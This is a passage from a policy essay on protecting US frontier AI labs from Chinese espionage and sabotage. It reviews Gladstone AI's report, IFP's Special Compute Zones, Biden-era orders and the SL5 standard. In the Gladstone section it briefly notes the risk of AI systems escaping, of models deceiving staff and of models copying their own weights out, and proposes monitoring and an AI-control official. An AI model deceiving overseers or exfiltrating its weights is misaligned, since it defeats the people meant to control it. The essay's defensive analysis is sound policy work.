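Trust would also require each side to check on the other. Giant data centers are visible, which makes them easy to attack but also lets inspectors and satellites count them. This visibility will help less over time if, as Aschenbrenner expects, better methods keep shrinking the cluster needed for a given job, because smaller sites are easier to hide.

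### The advocates' replies

Advocates of a national project reply that the race exists whether or not Washington declares one. Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and that he would rather the US government have it than the Chinese government. Aschenbrenner argues that neither side would keep to a treaty. American companies are racing each other in plain view. Colossus 2, a gigawatt data center, is as easy to photograph from space as a government site would be, and China has not openly attacked it.

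This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a large site is provocative in itself, but it is less convincing about a declared race. A company selling chatbots can serve customers in many countries and succeed without threatening China's survival, which is harder to say of a program that Congress funds to win a race against China. Chinese planners may care more about what a system can do than about who owns it, but a declared goal of dominance would still strengthen the case of those in Beijing who wanted a crash program or an attack.

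Advocates can also reply that the danger of sabotage is a reason to build secure facilities, because a hardened site is harder to sabotage than a commercial one. Most of the sabotage methods in *Superintelligence Strategy* rely on hackers, compromised insiders or exposed equipment, which air gaps, vetting and guards make harder to use. The consultancy Gladstone AI has reported that a cheap attack could disable a commercial data center for months.

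The reply is strong against the cheaper attacks, but isolation does not guarantee protection even from those. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, got into a plant with no internet connection. Guards at the fence also cannot protect distant power lines or stop a missile.

Hardening could also leave a frightened China to choose between accepting American dominance and using force, because it could no longer slow the project covertly. It might well accept, since a missile attack on American soil would risk nuclear war, or it might strike before the site was finished. The case for hardening is therefore much stronger if the project does not look like a bid for domination.

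### Isolation without a race

Racing and isolating labs are separate policies. The commission proposed a race without isolating the labs, while the draft SL5 standard would have companies isolate their labs without a declared race. The sabotage objection applies mainly to the race, because it holds that China fears what the United States might do with superintelligence, and securing a model's weights does not make the model more capable.

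Secrecy can still be alarming. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that their scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. If hundreds of leading AI researchers suddenly disappeared into a guarded site, Chinese intelligence would probably draw a similar conclusion, whatever Washington said about its intentions.

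The deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe also depends on each side seeing roughly what the other is doing. China would have to guess what a perfectly sealed project was doing, and might assume the worst. The three suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that could confirm whether a project kept to agreed limits without revealing its secrets. In principle, a government could keep its weights and methods secret while letting a rival verify the size of its training runs. Nobody has shown that the two countries would agree to this, and inspections would give spies a new route into the facility.

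*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for stronger information security to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, as part of a nonproliferation policy that includes tracking chips and building safeguards into models. It recommends putting large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Remote, well-guarded data centers are much of what advocates of isolation want.

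The disagreement is about which attackers to plan for. RAND's SL3 should stop terrorist groups, while classified-grade isolation is meant to reach SL5 and stop a major state's intelligence services. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely mainly on deterrence to deal with China. Deterrence might stop China from bidding for dominance itself, but it would do little to stop a theft that the United States never noticed.

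## Gladstone AI's plan for a secured superintelligence project, April 2025

Aschenbrenner listed only some of the security measures that isolation would require, and the commission listed none. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent about a year working out the details. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how China could steal or sabotage an American superintelligence project, and what the United States would have to build to prevent it.

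The Harris brothers take no position on whether the government should start such a project. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris called their report "a bit of a Rorschach test". Some readers had complained that the brothers were promoting a project, while the host, Nathan Labenz, thought the problems they listed were a good reason not to start one.

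### The investigation

GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* calls Gladstone a four-person firm and says it interviewed more than 200 people for an earlier study of AI risk, which the State Department commissioned in 2022. For the new report, the brothers interviewed over 100 people in 12 months, including intelligence officers, lab researchers and executives, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a working AI data center with former members of elite US special forces units. Their introduction mentions visits to data centers, but they describe only this one in any detail.

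Touring the site with people who had attacked similar facilities was a sensible way to find weaknesses that ordinary security audits miss. Jeremie Harris told Labenz that specialists would often propose a defense, and another contact would then describe an attack that made it useless.

Outsiders can check very little of the report. Almost every interviewee is anonymous, and the brothers rarely say how many people agreed with each statement. Rows of asterisks replace the most sensitive passages, and the brothers randomized the length of the gaps so that nobody can tell how much is missing. The missing passages include the method of the cheapest attack, most of the evidence on advanced eavesdropping, and much of the plan for slowing China down. There are good reasons to hide unfixed weaknesses, but readers then have to take the claims about them on trust. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable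 to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo writes that the brothers told him the full version had circulated in the Trump White House, which did not respond to his request for comment.

### A $20,000 attack

The best-known finding combines two people's estimates. A special forces operator thought someone could destroy a key component of the data center for "under 20k" dollars, assuming the attacker already had the necessary parts. The site's head of security guessed that repairs would take a year, or at least six months. Harris and Harris conclude that $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. They say they know of no widely used security assessment that considers this attack.

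The repair estimate is more credible than the cost estimate, because it comes from the person responsible for the site and suppliers of many of the components have backlogs of several years. The cost estimate is one operator's judgment, and nobody tried the attack. The brothers are also loose with the figures. On The Cognitive Revolution, they described a $10 billion facility. These weaknesses matter little, because even $200,000 would be trivial for a government.

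The brothers put the price of the fix at a few hundred thousand dollars, far less than a tenth of one percent of what the site cost. So this finding is a strong argument for requiring commercial data centers to install cheap protection, but a weak one for moving frontier training into government facilities.

Perrigo also reports two incidents that the brothers heard about from officials and data center operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading US technology company's AI data center. In the other, an attack on a single component of a similar site would have shut it down for months if successful. He names neither the companies nor the attackers.

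The brothers do not think anyone can build a perfectly secure data center. Edouard Harris told Labenz that a cruise missile would destroy any of them. They want enough protection that an attacker would have to commit serious resources, so that the United States could identify the attacker and retaliate. This partly answers Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's point about missiles, though it depends on China believing the threat of retaliation. To find out which defenses work, the brothers suggest starting with a test unit as small as a single chip, paying experts to attack it, and scaling up only after fixing the weaknesses the experts find.

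They also argue that a project in a race cannot prevent theft without also preventing sabotage. If an attack destroyed its only secure data center, the project would have to stop or move its models somewhere they would be easier to steal.

### Chinese-made components

An attacker could also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. Harris and Harris say that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Data center operators told them that some other components have no suppliers outside China. Harris and Harris expect China to delay deliveries of such components if it thinks an American project is close to success.

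Their most worrying example is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power. It keeps running when the server is off and can read the low-level software that starts the machine, so whoever controls the chip has privileged access to the server. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's supply. The brothers assume that China is already trying to infiltrate ASPEED, but cite no evidence that it has succeeded.

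The AI chips had a similar problem. The brothers calculated that the Arizona factory of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could produce the equivalent of 11.5 million Nvidia H100 chips a year, more than a five-gigawatt site could power. But nearly all of TSMC's capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, was in Taiwan, and a planned packaging plant in Arizona was not due until 2028.

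Inspecting equipment on arrival would help, but the brothers say it would miss some forms of tampering. A former intelligence official told them the only guaranteed defense is to control every step from the mine to installation. They admit that moving these industries to the United States would take years, and they thought the decisive training runs might come between 2026 and 2028. A new site built on that schedule would therefore contain many of the same suspect parts as the old ones. They propose a workaround but have redacted it.

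### Signals through the wall, and the retrofit claim

TEMPEST is the government's name for spying on computers through the faint radio waves, sounds and vibrations they give off, and for the defenses against it. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution about published research in which malicious software on an air-gapped computer reads the machine's memory in a deliberate rhythm, and a receiver a few feet away picks up the resulting radio signal.

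At a thousand bits per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 250 years to leak, so such signals are usually thought to carry too little data to steal a frontier model. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second, and a thief could use it to unlock a copy of the weights obtained in some other way. Harris and Harris think some governments may be able to steal weights directly under certain conditions. The only support they could publish is a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from its power consumption, which is far short of copying a frontier model's weights.

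Defending against TEMPEST attacks affects the shape of the building, because servers must stand well away from the walls. If a data hall is too small, the owner would have to demolish and rebuild it. This is the clearest reason Gladstone AI gives for its claim that existing data centers cannot be retrofitted to the required standard, which it takes to be SL5.

Gladstone AI varies in how confidently it claims that existing sites cannot be retrofitted to SL5. In one passage it says only that this "probably" cannot be done, in another it cites the "preliminary conclusion" of several unnamed teams, and elsewhere it states the claim as fact. Yet it also wants the government to fund experimental retrofits, and expects the government to retrofit key sites urgently if it leaves the decision too late. The most sensible reading is that owners can make existing sites much safer, but probably cannot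 reach SL5 without rebuilding most of the facility.

Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the country could end up with dozens of "stranded assets". That is an exaggeration unless every AI data center needs SL5, since a site that does not meet that standard could still serve ordinary customers.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives the claim some indirect support. It proposes purpose-built SL5 sites and says companies could build them now with proven technology. But these sites would only run finished models, with fixed software and few outside connections. Researchers who train models change their software constantly, so a training site would be harder to design.

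### Staff with ties to China

Much of what China would want is knowledge in people's heads. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single new method can cut the cost of training a frontier model tenfold, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. The brothers cite DeepSeek as proof, because it combined three new but fairly simple techniques to achieve a gain of that size.

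A senior researcher at one lab estimated that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad, and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. The brothers say that China's Ministry of State Security presses people with family or property in China, including some US citizens of Chinese descent, to pass on information. The pressure typically starts with a relative's career or medical care and can end with imprisonment. One former official told them that a power cut at a Berkeley dormitory terrified Chinese students because they could not make a compulsory check-in with their handlers. The official's account was secondhand, repeating what a dormitory assistant had told counterintelligence staff.

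There is better-sourced evidence that China seeks out such people. Lohn (2026) told the USCC in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* that the Chinese Communist Party had tempted or coerced AI researchers into going to China, although he called its incentives to steal American AI "mixed".

Gladstone AI recommends intense vetting that covers family and travel, continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, and reviews of personal phones and laptops. It considers the government's clearance process too slow and would use private background checks instead, with an executive order allowing labs to hire and fire based on the results. For foreign talent, it would expand Limited Access Authorization, a program that lets national laboratories employ non-citizens. It leaves open what should happen to researchers who fail the vetting, and it redacted the legal powers it proposes.

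Labenz objected that the scheme was starting to sound "a lot more like China". He imagined researchers sleeping on site with their calls monitored, perhaps as the only alternative to expelling Chinese nationals and even Chinese Americans. Jeremie Harris had already brought up the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as the extreme to which such an argument could lead. He answered that Chinese people are the main victims of this coercion, that Chinese researchers have done a great deal for American AI, and that somebody still has to describe the problem. Edouard Harris added that scientists on the original Manhattan Project had agreed to let censors read their mail.

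This answers the charge of malice but only part of the objection. The risk of coercion through relatives is a reason to ask every researcher about family abroad, whatever their ethnicity. The brothers do recommend asking about family, but they emphasize Chinese descent so much that a lab could easily screen for that instead. Screening by descent would also miss people. Edouard Harris mentioned Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union despite the censors. Fuchs was a German who spied out of communist conviction, so a search for people with ties to Russia would probably have missed him.

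Excluding Chinese researchers also creates a security risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the obstacles they face in staying in the United States and the growing appeal of China's own AI companies. A researcher who leaves an American lab because of suspicion may well take her knowledge to one of those companies.

### Lab culture

Harris and Harris blame much of the labs' poor security on a habit of putting speed first. One researcher told them of a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. The first gave users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the second would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said management knew about both and left them unfixed for months.

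OpenAI told Perrigo that it was unclear what these claims referred to, that they "appear outdated", and that a committee of its board oversaw a rigorous security program. The brothers accept that most labs had improved somewhat since their earlier investigation. The Washington Times (2024) reported some of those earlier findings, including that researchers took their laptops to Starbucks to work. One lab's security official had said he was not worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The brothers rightly found this naive, since a spy has good reason to hide what he has stolen. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously. The State Department stressed that Gladstone's assessment did not represent the government's views.

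Another former OpenAI researcher thought the company's leaders understood the danger and had decided to accept it. He believed they expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, but expected to lose everything if they fell behind in the race. He admitted he was guessing. If he is right, better advice would change little, and it would take rules or money to make the labs act.

Labs have since hired more counterintelligence staff. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, Ma (2026) counts nine counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

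### "Almost certainly" penetrated

The brothers' most serious claim is that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. This claim rests mainly on the judgment of one unnamed former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence. They also cite public cases, such as phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, and the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. In their earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that foreign governments regularly stole leading models' weights. A former intelligence official also said that unpublished Google research had ended up with university students in China.

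Gladstone AI does not define "penetrated". If it means that China has at least one source inside a lab, the claim is easy to believe. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab has 2,000 employees and each has a one in 1,000 chance of secretly helping China. If these chances are independent, the probability that the lab has at least one informant is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent, so even a low rate of disloyalty makes an informant likely. But the probability that five such labs all have an informant is 0.86^5, or slightly less than half. For "all" the labs to be "almost certainly" penetrated, the rate of disloyalty would have to be higher, or hackers would have to get into the labs that have no informant.

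Harris and Harris go further and advise readers to assume that the Chinese government knows all of the labs' algorithmic secrets. The assumption is cautious and perhaps wise for planning, but the evidence they were able to publish falls well short of showing that this has happened. An informant on one team would not know everything, and none of their public cases shows a loss on that scale.

Outside experts have mostly supported the narrower claim that the labs are vulnerable, though their statements do not show that China has sources in every lab. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had hacked Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than any gang. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal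 technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

The brothers also report, citing unnamed former officials, that Chinese entities secretly fund environmental groups to delay data centers with lawsuits. *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, urges more care with such claims. It argues that local resistance to data centers and the reported targeting of Nvidia's chief executive by a suspected Chinese operative are not evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign.

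### What the brothers would build

In April 2025 Harris and Harris thought the United States might need to break ground within months on a new, fully secure data center using about a gigawatt of power. They would put it on undeveloped land far from any city, perhaps in the Midwest, where spies would be easier to notice and an attack would kill fewer people. Research staff would also move to secure buildings. Large gas turbines could supply three to five gigawatts at one site if the government waived environmental rules. Nobody could hide a site that size from China, but Harris and Harris advised against splitting it up because spies could tap the cables between the parts.

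Gladstone AI would have the project slow China's progress and secure American research before pushing ahead toward superintelligence. Gladstone argues that the United States has no real lead while China can steal whatever the labs discover, so faster research would help China at least as much. The commission's plan put the race first and included hardly any security.

To slow China down, a counterintelligence team inside the project would run offensive operations against Chinese AI efforts from the first day. Special forces and intelligence specialists repeatedly told the brothers that defense alone would fail. The brothers admit that such operations could escalate, but argue that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke China anyway.

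Sabotaging Chinese labs is the riskiest part of the plan because it would give China a reason to retaliate and good grounds to think the site was part of a bid for dominance. The brothers would add an offensive campaign to the measures most likely to win broad support, and the redactions hide what the campaign would involve.

The site would also have to prevent AI systems from escaping. Twelve current or former lab researchers gave the brothers estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, typically between 10 and 80 percent. The brothers want staff to watch for models that deceive people or try to copy their own weights out of the facility. An official responsible for AI control would report directly to the project's leaders, and several leaders would have to approve the most dangerous training runs.

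Many of their recommendations do not depend on a national project, and Edouard Harris told Labenz that most were worth carrying out in any case:

- Intelligence agencies would brief the labs regularly on threats and declassify useful warnings quickly.
- The National Security Agency and private experts would test the labs' defenses by trying to break in.
- Former special forces operators would review the designs of new data centers before construction.
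- The military's process for approving software would expand to cover the libraries that AI researchers use.
- Companies would develop tools that make high-security research less tedious, possibly with a subsidy.
- The government would promise to buy American-made management chips and other critical parts.

These steps would cost much less than a new site, and few of them require anyone to believe that superintelligence is close.

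### Ownership and funding

Harris and Harris deliberately leave open whether the government should nationalize the labs, put them under contract or offer them incentives. They think that if one department had to oversee the project, it would probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear weapons. Most of the specialists they asked, including people in government, doubted that the government could manage such fast-moving work day to day. The brothers therefore expect a public-private partnership in which officials supervise from a distance and closely monitor only security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

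Paying for the project is a harder problem. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which Gladstone AI puts at almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending. It expects a secure project to cost significantly more than that each year. Aschenbrenner assumed that Congress would pay, but Gladstone AI thinks Congress would do so only after AI had shown obviously catastrophic abilities, when it would probably be too late to build a secure site.

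Gladstone AI proposes that private investors keep paying for better models and earn a return from any that the project could safely sell, while the government pays for security, AI control and oversight. It does not say who would decide whether a model was safe to sell. Investors would want a lenient standard, but the most capable models, which would bring in the most money, would also have the strongest case for being kept inside the project.

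## Federal land and faster permits in return for security

Gladstone AI wanted the government to pay for security and private investors to pay for better models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington innovation policy think tank, proposed in early 2025 that AI companies pay for both. In exchange, the government would help them get electricity, because a lack of power was delaying their data centers more than any lack of money.

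### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where federal agencies would remove obstacles to building training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. One cluster would use as much power as several large nuclear plants produce and be about 50 times the size of the largest cluster running at the time. Together, the zones would eventually hold tens to hundreds of gigawatts. Companies prefer to serve customers from nearby data centers, but they can train models wherever there is power. IFP would therefore look for places with nuclear plants, retiring coal plants or good geothermal resources, and for federal land, where local governments have little control.

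In return for security, the government would mostly offer speed. Energy projects on federal land, or with federal money, need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). A full environmental impact statement took 4.6 years on average in 2012. The Energy Department typically takes a day or two to process a categorical exclusion, which covers activities that an agency has already judged to have little environmental effect. IFP wants more of these exclusions, starting with early work such as design and site studies. It also wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to lend money to power projects and move their orders for turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' queues.

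Speed is worth much more to AI companies than cheap power. IFP estimates that a data center using Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over four years, while electricity cost about $550 per chip a year. For 100,000 chips, that is $1.1 billion a year for the data center and $55 million for power, so even free electricity would save only about 5 percent.

### Why companies underspend on security

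IFP calls the labs' weak security a market failure. If China steals a model, much of the harm falls on the American public, so the company has too little reason to prevent the theft. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers may fall behind one that does not.

Suppose two companies are racing to release similar models, with $10 billion of profit at stake (all figures here are invented). They split the profit evenly if they finish together; otherwise, the first to finish gets $7 billion and the other gets $3 billion. Strong security costs $1 billion and slows a company enough that it would finish behind a rival without it. A company without strong security can expect to lose $2 billion to theft.

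| Who pays for security | Company A earns | Company B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Only A | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Only B | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Both | $4 billion | $4 billion |

A and B each earn $1 billion more by skipping security, whatever the other does. So both skip it and earn $3 billion each, although they would earn $4 billion each if both paid for it. Harm to the public, which the table leaves out, makes the result even worse.

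The government could offer faster permits to any company that pays for security. If the permits are worth more than $1 billion to each company, paying becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. But if full isolation cost $4 billion, because it slowed down every experiment, the permits would have to be worth more than that. An offer that gets companies to buy better locks and hire guards might be far too small to get them to move their researchers into a SCIF.

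A law requiring both companies to pay for security would also solve the problem, without a reward. IFP designed its plan around powers the president already had, while a general security law would probably need an act of Congress.

The argument's weak point is that IFP does not estimate how far a secure lab would fall behind less careful ones.

### The security IFP asked for

IFP lists seven existing standards and certifications that companies in the zones should meet. They include the top level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, and FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services that handle the government's unclassified data. Several protect "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. The standards are far less strict than the rules for a SCIF, and IFP says they are not a complete defense against the most sophisticated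 attackers.

IFP would have the government fill the gap by helping the companies directly. The Defense and Energy Departments would advise on the design of secure clusters. Intelligence agencies would screen staff, track equipment shipments, and test security by trying to break in. Federal research programs would work on keeping data encrypted across a whole cluster, even while the chips are processing it.

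In March 2025, in comments for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, IFP (2025) also asked the Defense Department to build and run a pilot AI cluster at SL4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale. It wrote that no AI training data center had reached SL4, but that one probably could within a few years. It argued that existing classified data centers were a poor model because they did not have to deliver the performance and scale that AI requires.

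IFP was therefore asking for less than Aschenbrenner or Gladstone AI, in a form that companies were more likely to accept.

### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden had already addressed both espionage and permits, though at first separately. He signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) on October 24, 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essay. It states that foreign governments "almost certainly" want to take American advances in AI and use them for their own security goals. It adds that they had previously stolen American science through research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking.

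Biden gave agencies several tasks:

- White House staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to recommend how intelligence priorities could better cover threats to American AI.
- Intelligence officials and other agencies had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt them.
- The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose secret training techniques or improvements in algorithms.
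- Agencies were to give AI developers timely information on cybersecurity and counterintelligence, as Bloomberg Government reported in *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024).

These orders all went to the government. AI companies could expect warnings and some help, but did not have to improve their security in return. Biden also told White House staff in the memorandum to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, again without asking the companies for anything. The memorandum has a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

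Biden also made it a national security priority to bring skilled foreign AI researchers into the country. That priority would be hard to reconcile with a plan to put every researcher through the clearance system.

### Executive Order 14141

Less than three months later, on January 14, 2025, Biden linked permits to security in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease for frontier AI data centers, and to choose developers by the end of June 2025. The developers would own what they built, and would aim to start construction by January 1, 2026, and run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

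Security came up at every stage, from the application to the running of the site.

| Stage | What the order required | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A plan of proposed security measures, including rules on who and what could enter | Any minimum |
| Selection | Officials had to consider the applicant's security measures and ability to carry them out | How much this counted among 16 criteria |
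| Lease | Compliance with standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, covering model weights among other things | Which standards |
| Investors | Disclosure of who was funding the project, and limits on anyone the departments thought a security risk | How to judge the risk |
| Models | An agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to study and evaluate models from the site | Which tests, and what followed from a bad result |
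| Computing hardware | Compliance with Defense Department rules due within a year, and similar Energy Department rules | Most of the content, apart from the use of FedRAMP High standards |

The lease standards mattered most. The Commerce Department was to choose them, acting through NIST and its AI Safety Institute and consulting the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs. It was to identify "available standards and guidelines", but no standard written for frontier training was available. NIST was still holding a workshop on securing AI data centers in July 2026. The order also directed the institute to develop guidelines for frontier training, but set no deadline.

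None of these clauses specifies the attacker a site should withstand or requires an air gap or cleared staff. Officials could have used them to require something close to SL5, or could have accepted good commercial practice. The departments could also omit a requirement if they did not think it served national defense, national security or the public interest.

The timetable was also a problem, because developers were supposed to start building on January 1, 2026, but the hardware rules were not due until January 14. A company might have poured its foundations before it knew the rules. Some security measures affect the shape of a building, so adding them after construction had begun could have been expensive.

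The lease standards also covered only property at the site or connected with work done there. They would have covered weights trained at the site, but probably not a new training method that researchers worked out at the company's headquarters.

IFP agreed with the idea behind the order but made three criticisms. The order offered federal land without a full plan for the permit delays that come with it, or for the shortage of gas turbines. It required clean energy, although IFP thought companies would need natural gas in the near term. And its security rules were too weak to protect the most important technology from China.

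The first two criticisms, which concern what companies would get from the deal, help explain why the third was hard to fix. IFP cites the CHIPS Act, under which the Commerce Department can take back subsidies from chipmakers that break security conditions. Under Biden's order, by contrast, AI companies would pay every cost, including market rent and the government's own environmental reviews, and would have to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour. This left the government in a weak position to ask for costly security as well.

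### Revocation and the Energy Department sites

Biden left office six days after signing the order. The Trump administration supported using federal land, and in April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 possible sites. In July President Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with one that aimed to speed up permits for large data centers but kept none of the security clauses. The AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for technical standards for high-security data centers but did not make them a condition of using federal land.

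The Energy Department chose four sites to move forward with: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In July 2026 it picked the investment firm Brookfield to develop Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), private investors will put more than $100 billion into a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and construction should finish in 2031.

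The same month, the department's nuclear weapons agency chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, where the government once made plutonium for bombs. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt data center with two gigawatts of its own power. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press overview from that month, covers both projects and a similar one in Ohio but mentions no developer for Idaho.

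Companies submitted proposals for Oak Ridge in late 2025, but in August 2026 the department turned them all down for the time being, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said the department would focus on completing and signing leases at Paducah and the Ohio site.

There is no public evidence that any lease signed by late 2026 has terms meant to stop a state attacker. The Department of Energy discussed jobs, electricity bills and power plants in its Paducah announcement, but not theft. World Nuclear News reported no security terms at Savannah River either, although Amentum was still negotiating at the time. A lease might contain unannounced terms, some of which the government may want to keep secret.

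Brookfield and Amentum, which are not AI labs, will build and run data centers for other companies, so a lease that bound only the developer would do little to control the tenant's researchers or software. Biden's order had covered both the owners and the operators of a site.

### Building on private land

A company that dislikes the security conditions can build somewhere else. A private site with its own power may avoid NEPA review, while an energy project on federal land triggers one automatically. Colossus 2, the first gigawatt data center, stands on private land. Companies that care least about security are the most likely to refuse, and each refusal makes the bargain worse for everyone who accepts. In the two-company example, if B finds its own power and skips security, A can still lose the race.

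IFP answers that the zones could include private sites and would attract companies mainly with loans, quick permits and scarce equipment. The turbine maker GE Vernova had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. If the government gave the zones' orders priority, a company outside them might wait years for a turbine. The offer would then be hard to refuse, but closer to pressure than to a voluntary exchange.

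Offering federal land and faster permits in return for security works only if the government reserves these benefits for companies that accept the conditions. After Trump offered faster permits to large data centers in general, companies had less reason to accept security rules in return.

Federal land has become more attractive since IFP wrote. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports that officials are using it partly to get around growing local opposition. According to Pounds, both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. The government also controls electricity that companies want. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Secretary was helping decide which AI company would get it at the Ohio site. The government therefore had something to bargain with,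 but there is no public sign that it asked for protection against espionage in return.

Companies could also build abroad. Governments in the Persian Gulf were offering cheap energy and large investments, and might require less security in return. IFP replies that the United States has better engineers, that American export controls could cut off a foreign site's chips, and that US intelligence agencies can protect a domestic site more easily. That protection matters more to the government than to a company that already spends too little on security. Export controls are the more convincing deterrent, provided companies expect the government to enforce them.

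### Construction delays

Security conditions would probably slow construction. Developers would have to vet workers, inspect equipment and wait for officials to approve designs, and they might have to alter a half-finished building if the rules changed. Biden's order also set conditions on labor, clean power, American-made chips and access for small companies. A developer that needed approval on all of them could easily lose the time that faster permits had saved.

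IFP replies that the faster permits would save more time than the security would take. A project that skipped a four-year review but spent an extra year on security would finish three years sooner. The government would also do some of the slow work, such as screening staff and testing designs. IFP cites Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that helped produce a COVID vaccine in nine months, as proof that agencies can move fast when they have to.

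The time saving is uncertain, however, because IFP's plan to skip reviews on this scale relies partly on untested readings of the law. IFP suggests that the Defense Production Act might let agencies waive NEPA for important projects, but admits that projects under the act had always gone through NEPA review. Opponents could sue, and a long court case could use up the years the waiver was meant to save. Exclusions for design work and site studies are legally safer but would save less time.

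A fairer test would compare a federal site that has strict security conditions with one that doesn't, but no such pair exists. Paducah does show that a project can be slow for other reasons. Its developers have announced no special security measures, yet they expect to finish in 2031, four years after the date Biden set for sites that were supposed to have such measures.

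## The SL5 standard: isolation run by the companies themselves

In January 2025 President Biden told the Commerce Department to choose security standards for AI data centers on federal land, but nobody had written one for frontier training. Two months later the SL5 Task Force formed to produce one. The task force's draft is the main alternative to a government project. It includes an air gap, buildings based on SCIF rules and vetted staff, all under the companies' control.

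### The Task Force and its aim

The Task Force started as a project of a nonprofit, the Institute for Security and Technology, led by Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes about 50 participants, but by March 2026 the technical group alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. They say the people listed do not necessarily endorse the draft, so the list is not evidence that any company has committed to it. MATS, a research training program, describes SL5 in *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio,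 Guy (SL5 Task Force)* as an organization that Thiergart founded and runs as chief executive.

The Task Force wants the slow preparations for SL5 finished by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This makes it easier for companies to take part, because they don't have to adopt SL5 or slow down yet. But somebody has to pay for special buildings and chips years before they are needed, and a company in a close race has the same reason to put that off as it has to skimp on security today.

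The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a lab that has almost automated its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than selling access to it. This partly solves a problem in Aschenbrenner's plan, which would have cut paying customers off from the best models. Under the draft, a company could keep its strongest model on the isolated network for research and sell weaker ones over the internet.

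Each company would decide which of its models are "covered", meaning capable enough to need SL5. A company that wanted to sell its best model online could set the threshold just above that model's capabilities.

### What existing standards lack

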